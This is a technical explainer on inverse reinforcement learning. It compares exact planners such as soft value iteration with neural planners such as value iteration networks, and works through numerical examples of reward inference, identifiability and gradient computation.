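# Exact and neural planners in inverse reinforcement learning

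## What the planner does in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that in many real problems the reward is unknown, and the nearest thing to it is a log of decisions, such as workers choosing between job offers or expert pilots flying a helicopter.

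Economists came to the same problem separately and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that the two fields have converged on similar equations. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes. The researchers reported that route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

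The reward's purpose determines how accurate it must be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitation from preference elicitation. An engineer who wants a car to copy a good driver can accept a wrong reward if it produces the right driving. But an assistant that pursues the driver's aims by other means, on other roads, needs the right reward. Inferring the right reward requires a planner, which is a model of how wants turn into actions.

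### Rewards, policies and values

Both fields describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and sometimes a horizon, the number of steps the problem lasts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) splits the MDP into the reward $r$ and a world model $w$, which holds the states, actions, transition probabilities and horizon. This split suits IRL because the observer usually knows the world model but not the reward.

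A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward that someone following it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. The value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from then on, written $Q(s,a)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

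$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action, $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the best next action. Because this defines $Q$ in terms of itself, the usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess and repeatedly recomputes $Q$ from the previous estimate until the values stop changing. Each pass multiplies the error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. Rawat and Rust warn that convergence is very slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Cutting the error a hundredfold can take 44 passes when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

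A perfectly rational person would take the action with the highest $Q$ every time. People do not, and many IRL methods allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator (the person or simulated agent whose behaviour the observer sees) is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call $\beta$ the rationality constant. When $\beta$ is zero, choices are uniformly random, and as it grows they become closer to optimal. Under this rule, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

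### The planner and its inverse

A planner is a function $D$ that takes a world model and a reward and returns a policy, $D(w,r) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe it as the part that maps reward to policy and contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Skalse and Abate use the term "behavioural model" for much the same object. Value iteration followed by Boltzmann choice is one planner. The same procedure with a lower discount factor is another, which represents a more short-sighted person. The discount factor belongs to the planner, not the world model, because how heavily someone discounts the future is a fact about that person.

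The planner can also account for false beliefs, though less naturally. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rohin Shah about the 2019 paper, objected that many of the biases psychologists describe are mistakes about the world and have little to do with planning. Shah replied that one can treat the planner as first turning the true world model into a false one and then planning with that. This works formally, but it implies that the planner starts with an accurate world model, and Shah agreed with Filan that this is a poor description of how people think.

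IRL infers a reward by inverting a planner. The demonstrator has a true reward $r^*$, and the observer sees the policy $\pi_D = D(w, r^*)$, where $D$ is the demonstrator's planner. The observer then picks a planner $f$, which may differ from $D$, and looks for a reward $\hat r$ with $f(w, \hat r) = \pi_D$. The observer has to make some assumption about $f$, because behaviour alone does not separate a person's reward from their bias. Once $f$ is fixed, only the reward can be adjusted to fit the policy, so any error in $f$ ends up in $\hat r$.

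### One now or more later

A single decision is enough to show this. A person can take a reward of 1 now, or wait one step and receive $y$. Suppose that the person's discount factor is 0.9, that $y$ is 2 and that $\beta$ is 1. Taking the immediate reward is worth 1, and waiting is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. A Boltzmann-rational person waits with probability

$$\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1} + e^{1.8}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

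The observer works backwards from the 0.69. The log odds, $\ln(0.69/0.31)$, are 0.8, which equals the difference between the two values, $\gamma y - 1$, so $\gamma y = 1.8$. An observer who knows that the discount is 0.9 recovers $y = 2$, while one who assumes a discount of 0.5 recovers $y = 3.6$. Both estimates reproduce the 0.69 perfectly, so the observer can't detect the wrong discount from the quality of the fit.

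The error causes harm when circumstances change. If the person can have either 3 or $y$ immediately, 3 is the better choice, because $y$ is really worth 2. An assistant that uses the estimate of 3.6 gives them $y$ instead. Observing the person's choices with a longer delay could expose the error. If $y$ arrives after two steps, the person waits with probability 0.65, whereas a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 3.6 predict about 0.48. This check helps only if the observer is right that the person discounts by a constant factor.

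The example also simplifies the observer's task in two ways. First, it treats the immediate reward of 1 as known, but the choice probability determines only the difference in value between the two options, so rewards of 0 now and 0.89 later fit just as well, as do 10 and 12. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a normalisation such as giving an outside option a reward of zero. Second, the example supplies the exact probability, whereas a real observer has only a count of choices. If the person waits 64 times in 100 instead of 69, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate of $y$ drops to 1.75.

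Randomness in the choices is still useful, because a person who never erred would wait every time, and the observer would learn only that $y$ exceeds 1.11. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. The observer can misjudge the amount of randomness without misranking plans. For example, an observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ can fit the same 0.69 by halving both rewards, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Skalse and Abate rely on a general result that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in $\beta$, provided that the observer may rescale the whole reward. If the immediate reward is held at 1, the observer cannot rescale, and $y$ comes out at 1.56.

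A wrong discount is more dangerous. In the example, the resulting error stays in proportion to the error in the discount, and assuming a discount of 0.89 gives $y = 2.02$. Skalse and Abate prove that this need not hold in larger problems. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Rewards about 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated. For the standard models, any error in the discount, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

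The reason is a known ambiguity in the reward. For any function $\Phi$ of the states, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step leaves the policy unchanged, because the additions cancel over a whole course of action, apart from a constant. Under a slightly different discount $\gamma'$, they no longer cancel and leave $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$ at every step, where $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same fragility when the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong.

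These are worst-case results, so a single reward can break the guarantee, even one that no person would ever have. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the problems. The choice between 1 now and $y$ later restricts them so much that only one number is unknown, which is why its errors stay mild.

### Exact, differentiable, and right about the person

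Discussions of planners in IRL often run together whether a planner is exact, whether it is differentiable and whether it describes the demonstrator.

An exact planner, such as value iteration run until the values converge, solves its stated problem to numerical precision. It can still model the demonstrator wrongly. For example, value iteration with a discount of 0.5 solves the problem exactly for that discount, but still gives 3.6 for a demonstrator who discounts at 0.9.

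A differentiable planner's output changes smoothly with the reward, so an observer can compute gradients through it to find which way to adjust the reward to fit the behaviour better. For example, raising $y$ from 2 to 2.1 increases the Boltzmann probability of waiting from 0.69 to 0.71. A planner that always picks the best action waits with certainty in both cases, so the observer can't tell from this change which way to adjust the reward.

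Soft value iteration is both exact and differentiable. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. For the values 1 and 1.8, the maximum is 1.8 and the log-sum-exp is 2.17. Rawat and Rust show that the softened equation also has a unique solution, that applying the equation repeatedly converges to it, and that it varies smoothly with the reward's parameters. Soft value iteration solves a slightly different problem, in which the person receives a bonus for keeping their choices varied or, equivalently, responds to small influences that the observer cannot see. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the ordinary Bellman equation's.

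A neural planner is a neural network trained to return the policy that a planning algorithm or a demonstrator would produce. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network (VIN), which imitates value iteration with the convolution and max-pooling layers used in image-recognition networks. A VIN is differentiable, but its plans are generally only approximate.

| Planner | Exact? | Differentiable? | Whom it describes |
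|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, best action every time | Yes | No | Someone who never errs |
| Soft value iteration, discount 0.9 | Yes, for the softened problem | Yes | A patient person whose choices vary at random |
| Soft value iteration, discount 0.5 | Yes, for the softened problem | Yes | A short-sighted person whose choices vary at random |
| Value iteration network | No | Yes | Roughly, the demonstrator in its training data |

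The contrast that matters is between exact and neural planners, but the literature's terms obscure it. In their abstract, Shah and colleagues contrast "exact" with "differentiable" planners, yet the exact planner in their comparison was soft value iteration, which they chose because it is differentiable. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) likewise lists neural networks as "differentiable" planners, separately from ordinary MDP solvers.

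### Noise, bias, misspecification and planner error

Noise is random variation in the demonstrator's choices, like pressing the wrong lift button now and then. It has no consistent direction, and more observations average it out.

Bias is a systematic departure from optimal planning. Shah and colleagues give the example of people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but sometimes take the 100 dollars when day 30 comes. No constant discount factor $\gamma$ produces that reversal, because comparing $100\gamma^{30}$ with $110\gamma^{31}$ today is equivalent to comparing 100 with $110\gamma$ on day 30.

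If an observer mistakes bias for noise, more observations can make the inferences worse. In the example above, a Boltzmann-rational person would take the immediate 1 ten times in a row only about once in 120,000 sets of ten choices. If a real person does so out of impatience, the Boltzmann model fits far better with a lower $y$, and the observer concludes that the person never much wanted the later reward. The model's other explanation is that the person chose the immediate reward by chance each time, which Shah compared, in conversation with Filan, to a coin that happens to come up tails every time the person faces that situation. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a systematically biased person as noisy could give worse inferences than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether.

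Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's planner and the demonstrator, and it can lead to wrong inferences even when the observer's calculations are correct. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimates how long work takes. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

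Planner error is the gap between what a planner returns and the exact solution to the problem it was given. For example, a commuter might care only about arriving soon and take the quickest road. An observer correctly models how she chooses, but uses a route-finder that stops searching too early and returns a road four minutes slower. Because she passes up the route the observer believes is fastest, the observer infers that she dislikes something about it, perhaps its traffic lights. She has no view on traffic lights, and the observer would have had no reason to infer one if the route-finder had searched for longer.

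## Inferring a reward through an exact planner

An exact planner removes the error that misled the commuter's observer, whose route-finder stopped too early. To infer a reward with an exact planner, an observer guesses a reward, computes the policy it implies, checks where that policy disagrees with the data, and revises the guess.

### The procedure

The usual exact planner for this job is soft value iteration. The observer writes the reward as $r_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in it, and measures rewards in units that make the rationality constant $\beta$ equal to 1. The soft Bellman equation is then

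$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V_\theta(s'), \qquad V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}$$

and the policy is $\pi_\theta(a|s) = e^{Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)}$. To compare this policy with the data, the observer adds up the log probability of every action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took in state $s_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) = \sum_t \big[\,Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\,\big]$$

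This log-likelihood is at most zero, and it rises as the reward predicts the choices better. The full procedure, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in much the same form, has five steps:

1. Guess a value of $\theta$.
2. Run soft value iteration until the values stop changing.
3. Compute the policy and compare it with the demonstrator's choices.
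4. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$.
5. Move $\theta$ a small step along the gradient and return to step 2, stopping when the gradient is close to zero.

If the task lasts a fixed number of time steps, the planner computes the values for the last one and works backwards to the first, so step 2 needs no test for convergence. Economists use the same arrangement and call it a nested fixed point, because the planning problem must be solved completely for each trial reward.

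In many applications, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a road's length and its number of traffic lights. Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the log-likelihood is then concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak. They also found that the result depends on which demonstrations the learner uses at each update. In one gridworld, a learner that started with the demonstrations its current reward already explained well, and added harder ones later, ended with half the mismatch of a learner that used every demonstration each time.

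### Staying or leaving

A game with a single state is small enough to check the procedure by hand. In each round the player can stay, which pays $r$ and leads to another round, or leave, which pays nothing and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. Leaving has a value of 0 and staying has a value of $r + 0.9V$, so the soft Bellman equation becomes

$$V = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r + 0.9V}\right)$$

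Let $p$ be the probability of staying. The player leaves with probability $e^{-V}$, so $V = -\ln(1-p)$. Substituting this into the equation gives $r = \ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$. We can therefore calculate the correct reward in advance, though larger problems have no such formula.

Suppose the demonstrator stays 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to $r = 0.125$. An observer who guesses $r = -0.624$ and starts soft value iteration at $V = 0$ gets values of 0.43, 0.58, 0.64 and eventually 0.69 for $V$. At $V = 0.69$ the planner stays only half the time, so the observer has to raise $r$. The table shows the effect of changing $r$ by a tenth of the gradient at each update.

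| Updates so far | $r$ | Planner's probability of staying | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.624 | 0.50 | 3.83 |
| 1 | −0.241 | 0.70 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.91 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

After four updates the estimate is within 0.005 of the truth.

The player in the first row stays half the time, which under soft value iteration implies that the player dislikes staying, even though it looks like indifference. The soft planner gets a bonus for varied choices, and staying lets it choose again and earn more of that bonus. It therefore stays about 84 per cent of the time even when $r$ is zero, so a player who stays only half the time must have a reason to leave.

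The answer changes with another exact planner, which computes the values with ordinary value iteration and adds Boltzmann randomness only at the moment of choice. The inferred reward is then $r = 0$ for the player who stays half the time, and 0.220 instead of 0.125 for the one who stays 90 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that the original version of Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, used this combination. This planner treats randomness as a mistake that the person does not anticipate, whereas soft value iteration includes future randomness in the values. Both planners are exact, so the observer has to choose between them by deciding which problem the person is solving.

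### Unrolling the planner

To compute the gradient, the observer needs to know how the planner's values respond to the reward. In the game, a small increase in $r$ raises $V$ if the player stays this round, and raises it again through the discounted value of the next round:

$$\frac{dV}{dr} = p\left(1 + 0.9\,\frac{dV}{dr}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dV}{dr} = \frac{p}{1 - 0.9p}$$

This derivative is 0.909 at $p = 0.5$ and about 9.08 at $p = 0.99$. A player who rarely leaves collects $r$ for many more rounds, so a change in $r$ has about ten times the effect.

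Unrolling treats value iteration as one long sequence of calculations. The observer stores the result of every sweep, then works backwards through the results with the chain rule, as neural-network software does automatically. Shah and colleagues note that this back-propagation can recover a reward through any differentiable planner, and compare it to searching for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier.

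Each sweep in the chain carries the derivative one round further into the future. If the observer starts at the converged value of $V$ and back-propagates through $k$ more sweeps, the result is

$$p\left[1 + 0.9p + (0.9p)^2 + \dots + (0.9p)^{k-1}\right]$$

which is a fraction $1 - (0.9p)^k$ of the full derivative. Ten sweeps capture 99.97 per cent of it at $p = 0.5$ but only about 68 per cent at $p = 0.99$, or 6.22 out of 9.08. Capturing 99 per cent takes 6 sweeps in the first case and 40 in the second.

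An observer who starts from $V = 0$ does worse, capturing about 56 per cent in ten sweeps at $p = 0.99$, because the early sweeps use values that are too low and underestimate how often the player stays. Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020). The error in the unrolled gradient falls roughly geometrically with the number of iterations whenever each iteration shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor, as soft value iteration does.

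That factor approaches 1 in long-horizon tasks. With a discount of 0.99 and $p = 0.99$, ten sweeps capture only 18 per cent of the derivative, and it takes 230 sweeps to capture 99 per cent.

In the game, cutting the chain short shrinks the gradient but keeps its sign correct, so the observer still reaches the right reward, but more slowly. With many states, doing so can also change the gradient's direction. If a goal is fifteen steps away, ten sweeps cannot connect the demonstrator's first move to the goal's reward. The observer can then explain that move only by rewards nearer to the start, and may conclude that the demonstrator likes the states along the way when she only wants to reach the goal.

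Unrolling every sweep avoids this bias, but the memory it needs grows with the number of sweeps. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) removes the need to store earlier sweeps. It smooths the maximum in the Bellman equation, computes the values, and then uses a second iteration to compute the derivatives from those final values. In exchange, the observer has to maintain a separate table of derivatives for each adjustable number in the reward. The objective is also not concave, so the method restarts from several initial guesses.

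### Differentiating the solution

Implicit differentiation works from the converged values alone. Those values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, so when the reward changes slightly, both sides of the equation must change by the same amount. The formula $p/(1-0.9p)$ came from exactly this argument. With many states, the derivative with respect to one adjustable number $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} g$$

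Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and $g$ gives the average change in immediate reward at each state when $\theta$ changes.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, derived an equation of this kind for ordinary value iteration. In effect, the observer treats the change in reward as a reward and computes what the current policy would earn from it. This works except at isolated rewards where two actions tie for best and the derivative may not exist.

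The policy also depends on the reward, but away from ties a small enough change in reward leaves the best policy unchanged. As this would suggest, *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) found similar accuracy for a matrix inversion that holds the policy fixed and the fixed-point equation of Neu and Szepesvári, although it describes holding the policy fixed as an approximation. In soft value iteration the policy does shift, but it already maximises reward plus the bonus for variety, so a small shift has no first-order effect on the value.

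For large problems, the observer can solve the linear equation iteratively instead of inverting the matrix. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests starting each solution from the previous one, which should be close when the adjustable numbers have barely changed. In the game at $p = 0.99$, ten simple iterations starting from zero capture the same 68 per cent as ten unrolled sweeps. The main advantage of implicit differentiation is therefore that it uses less memory, since it stores only the final values. Grazzi and colleagues find that the two approaches take similar time, but that implicit differentiation becomes the more efficient of the two with a better linear solver, the conjugate gradient method.

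The formula holds only at the solution. If value iteration stops early, $P$ describes the wrong policy. In the game at $p = 0.99$, an observer who applies the formula after ten sweeps from zero gets 7.9 instead of 9.08. Unrolling the same ten sweeps is even further off, at 5.1. *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (Zhao, Xu and Wong, 2022) applies the method to value iteration networks and also reports a drop in performance with only about ten iterations.

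### Counting visits: maximum-entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL starts from the problem of imitation and gets the same gradient by counting features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an imitator that accumulates the same discounted features as the demonstrator, on average, earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. Usually many policies match the demonstrator in this way, and maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the one whose actions are as random as the match allows.

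Gleave and Toyer derive that policy by attaching a penalty weight to the mismatch in each feature. The solution is the policy that soft value iteration produces when the penalty weights are used as reward weights. They call it "(somewhat)" justified to interpret these weights as a reward, since the derivation doesn't involve what the demonstrator wants.

The same policy also makes the log-likelihood simpler. When the observer discounts the log probability of each choice by $\gamma^t$, most of the values cancel between one step and the next, leaving the demonstrator's discounted reward minus the planner's value at the start. The gradient is

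$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{planner}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If $\theta$ contains one reward for each state, the gradient for each state is the demonstrator's discounted visits to that state minus the planner's. If the demonstrator visits the park more often than the planner does, the observer should raise the estimated reward for the park.

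In the game, the demonstrator who stays 90 per cent of the time makes 4.74 discounted stays on average. The planner makes 0.91 under the first guess, and the difference is the 3.83 in the first row of the table. The planner's expected discounted stays equal $dV/dr$, so all three methods compute the same quantity. The matrix $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ is the sum $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$, which counts discounted visits. Unrolling adds the terms one by one, implicit differentiation solves for the total, and maximum-entropy IRL follows the planner's policy forward and counts the discounted visits.

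Both counts must cover the same period. Suppose the observer counts the stays of a demonstrator with $p = 0.99$ over whole games but follows the planner for only ten rounds. The demonstrator's count is 9.08, while even a planner that never leaves reaches only 6.5, so the observer would keep raising $r$ forever.

The cancellation also assumes that the outcomes of the demonstrator's moves match the transition probabilities, which Gleave and Toyer note is only approximately true of a finite sample. If someone takes a one-in-a-hundred gamble twice and wins both times, fitting the reward to visit counts attributes the luck to a preference for the prize. Using the log-likelihood of the choices alone avoids this mistake because it conditions on the states reached.

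Counting visits works well for complicated rewards because the observer doesn't have to back-propagate through the planner. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) computes the reward with a neural network, solves the planning problem, and then back-propagates the difference in visits through the reward network as the error signal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning*, applied this method to about 30 km of driving data to predict where an off-road vehicle would go. The model's error in predicting the drivers' choices was 0.69, compared with 0.87 for a network that copied the drivers' actions directly. To speed up convergence, they made the planner's most likely action more likely than its values implied. This change means the difference in visits is no longer exactly the gradient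 of the log-likelihood, but the predictions were still the best in their comparison.

Such shortcuts may do more harm when the goal is to recover the reward itself. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the published maximum-entropy algorithms are themselves approximate. These algorithms often generalise well enough, but exact gradients recovered better rewards in the paper's experiments.

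The causal method differs from the earlier, non-causal one when outcomes are uncertain. The non-causal method weights each complete course of events by its probability times the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this is correct when each action has a certain outcome, but otherwise implies a demonstrator who seeks risk. Suppose the demonstrator can choose between a sure reward of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 10. Soft value iteration gives the gamble a value of 0.1 and predicts that she takes it 13 per cent of the time. The non-causal method gives the winning outcome a weight of $0.01 \times e^{10}$, or about 220, against 7.4 for the sure reward, and predicts that she gambles 97 per cent of the time. If she actually gambled 13 per cent of the time, an observer using the non-causal method would conclude that the prize is worth 2.4 instead of 10.

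### What exact planning costs

Exact planning requires known transition probabilities and a set of states small enough to list. According to Rawat and Rust, each sweep of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to $|A||S|^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. Policy iteration instead solves a set of linear equations for the value of the current policy, improves the policy and repeats. It usually needs only a few rounds, but solving the equations takes about $|S|^3$ operations each time.

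For a 20-by-20 grid with four moves, one sweep takes roughly 640,000 operations and one policy-iteration solve takes 64 million. If policy iteration needs five solves, it takes as many operations as 500 sweeps. At a discount of 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold, so sweeping takes far fewer operations. At 0.999 the same reduction can take about 4,600 sweeps, and policy iteration needs about a ninth as many operations. These figures assume that every state can lead to every other, but on a real grid each move reaches only a few neighbours, and a program that skips the impossible transitions runs far faster.

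Policy iteration also lets the observer reuse much of the planning work when computing the gradient, because its linear equations and implicit differentiation both use the matrix $I - \gamma P$. The observer must repeat the whole computation at every reward update, though starting from the previous values usually shortens the later runs.

The number of states limits exact planning more than the discount does. Dividing each of $d$ continuous quantities into $N$ levels produces $N^d$ states. A vehicle's position on a 20-by-20 grid gives 400 states, and adding its velocity in two directions at the same resolution gives 160,000. One sweep then takes about 100 billion operations, and one policy-iteration solve takes about 4,000 trillion. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues limited the planner's states to position and supplied the vehicle's recent motion to the reward network instead.

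### Why several rewards fit equally well

The inferred reward is not unique, even with an exact planner. The observed policy determines only the differences in value between actions, which are $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, while the reward has $|S||A|$. In the game, there are two rewards to infer from one probability. The calculations above gave a single answer because they set the reward for leaving to zero. If that reward is $\ell$ instead, a stay reward of $0.125 + 0.1\ell$ produces the same 90 per cent probability of staying.

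The choice matters as soon as the game changes. Suppose that each stay now carries an even chance of ending the game anyway.

| Reward for leaving | Reward for staying | Stays in the original game | Stays in the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.30 | −0.105 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.125 | 90% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.225 | 90% | 50% |

In the top row, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability. Rawat and Rust use this reward to show how little a perfect fit proves. The reward reproduces any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and the planner doesn't need to look ahead, because the value of every state is zero. The rows differ by the same ambiguity that made a wrong discount dangerous: their rewards produce the same policy only while the transition probabilities stay the same.

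An observer who watches the person play both versions of the game can tell the three rewards apart. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. With only one environment, the observer has to assume the reward of one action in each state or restrict the reward to a few adjustable numbers, and a wrong assumption of either kind can still fit the data perfectly. For example, if the reward for leaving is 1, an observer who assumes it is 0 concludes that a single stay is worth more than leaving, when it is worth less than a quarter as much.

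Soft value iteration does remove one ambiguity. Neu and Szepesvári note that if the demonstrator always acts optimally, multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves it consistent with the behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. In soft value iteration, the size of the reward controls how random the choices are, so once the observer has fixed $\beta$, these rewards predict different behaviour.

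More demonstrations of the same kind do not help the observer infer rewards for states the demonstrator avoids. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards can agree everywhere the demonstrator went and still lead to different actions elsewhere. If neither the demonstrator nor the planner goes near a state, both visit counts are close to zero. The gradient for that state's reward is then also close to zero, so the reward stays near the observer's initial guess.

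## Using a neural network as the planner

An exact planner works only if the observer can specify the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's way of planning in advance. A neural planner can learn both from examples. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network (VIN), which Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) originally designed in *Value Iteration Networks* to find routes on maps that were absent from its training data.

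With the right weights and enough layers, a VIN carries out value iteration exactly. In practice it only approximates value iteration, because the weights come from training and the number of layers is limited.

### The network layer by layer

A VIN works on a grid of cells. Its input is a reward image with one or more numbers for each cell. In the maze tasks of Tamar and colleagues, a small network computes this image from a picture of the obstacles and the goal.

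The next layer is a convolution. For each action the network has a kernel, usually a 3-by-3 grid of weights. It places the kernel over every cell in turn, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the results. Applied to an image of the cells' values, this sum can replace the average over next states in the Bellman equation. Suppose that a move east succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips north or south 10 per cent of the time each, and that the discount is 0.9. With north at the top, the correct kernel for "east" is

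$$W_{\text{east}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.09 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.72 \\ 0 & 0.09 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the cell to the east has a value of 10 and the other neighbours have a value of 0, the kernel returns 7.2. Adding the current cell's reward, say −1, gives 6.2, which is the Bellman equation's value for moving east. In general, pass $k$ of the network computes

$$Q^{(k)}_a(i,j) = \sum_{m,n} \Big[ W^R_a(m,n)\,R(i+m,j+n) + W^V_a(m,n)\,V^{(k-1)}(i+m,j+n) \Big]$$

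Here $(i,j)$ is a cell, $m$ and $n$ run over its neighbourhood, $R$ is the reward image, and $W^R_a$ and $W^V_a$ are the kernels for action $a$. The network reproduces value iteration when $W^V_a$ holds the discounted transition probabilities and $W^R_a$ copies the reward of the central cell.

The convolution produces a separate image, called a channel, for each action. A max-pooling layer then takes the largest number across the action channels at each cell:

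$$V^{(k)}(i,j) = \max_a Q^{(k)}_a(i,j)$$

This step chooses the best action, as in the Bellman equation. Image-recognition networks usually pool over neighbouring pixels instead. The network feeds the new values back into the same convolution, together with the reward image, and repeats the cycle $K$ times. The designer chooses $K$ in advance, whereas ordinary value iteration runs until the values stop changing. An output layer then reads the action values at the demonstrator's current cell and turns them into a probability for each action.

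| Part | What the design fixes | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward image | A position on the grid for every reward | How to compute the image from a map |
| Convolution | Values depend only on nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere | The weights of the kernels |
| Max-pooling | The best action determines a cell's value | Nothing |
| Repetition | $K$ passes with the same weights | Nothing |
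| Policy output | Only the current cell's action values count | How values become probabilities |

The fixed parts reduce the amount of training data the network needs. Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with a version that had separate weights for each of the $K$ passes. On 16-by-16 maps, with a fifth of the training data, the ordinary VIN reached the goal 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent for the version with separate weights. On 28-by-28 maps, the VIN succeeded 97 per cent of the time, against 74 and 77 per cent for two image-recognition networks without a planning module.

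The network can also plan from photographs. It succeeded on 84.8 per cent of routes when given overhead images of Mars with no labels showing which ground was too steep. A conventional planner that used a separate obstacle detector, trained on the true slopes, succeeded on 90.3 per cent.

The design uses the same kernel in every cell, so a move east has the same effect in open ground as in front of a wall. The planning layers therefore can't represent a wall as something that blocks movement. Tamar and colleagues found that the network learned to compensate by giving obstacles a strongly negative reward, and the routes were still correct.

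This compensation is less acceptable when an observer wants to know the person's reward. Someone may walk around a wall without disliking it, but the reward image inside the network implies that she dislikes that spot. If a builder later puts a door in the wall, an assistant relying on that image would keep sending her the long way round.

### Training the planner, then freezing it

To infer a reward through a VIN, the observer first trains the network on tasks with known rewards and then holds its weights fixed. For a demonstrator who plans optimally, the procedure is:

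1. Generate many gridworlds with random rewards.
2. Solve each one with value iteration and record the policy.
3. Adjust the network's weights until it returns nearly the same policies for those worlds and rewards.
4. Freeze the weights.
5. Guess a reward for the demonstrator's world, run the network, and compare its policy with the demonstrator's.
6. Back-propagate the mismatch through the frozen network to the reward, change the reward slightly, and run the network again.

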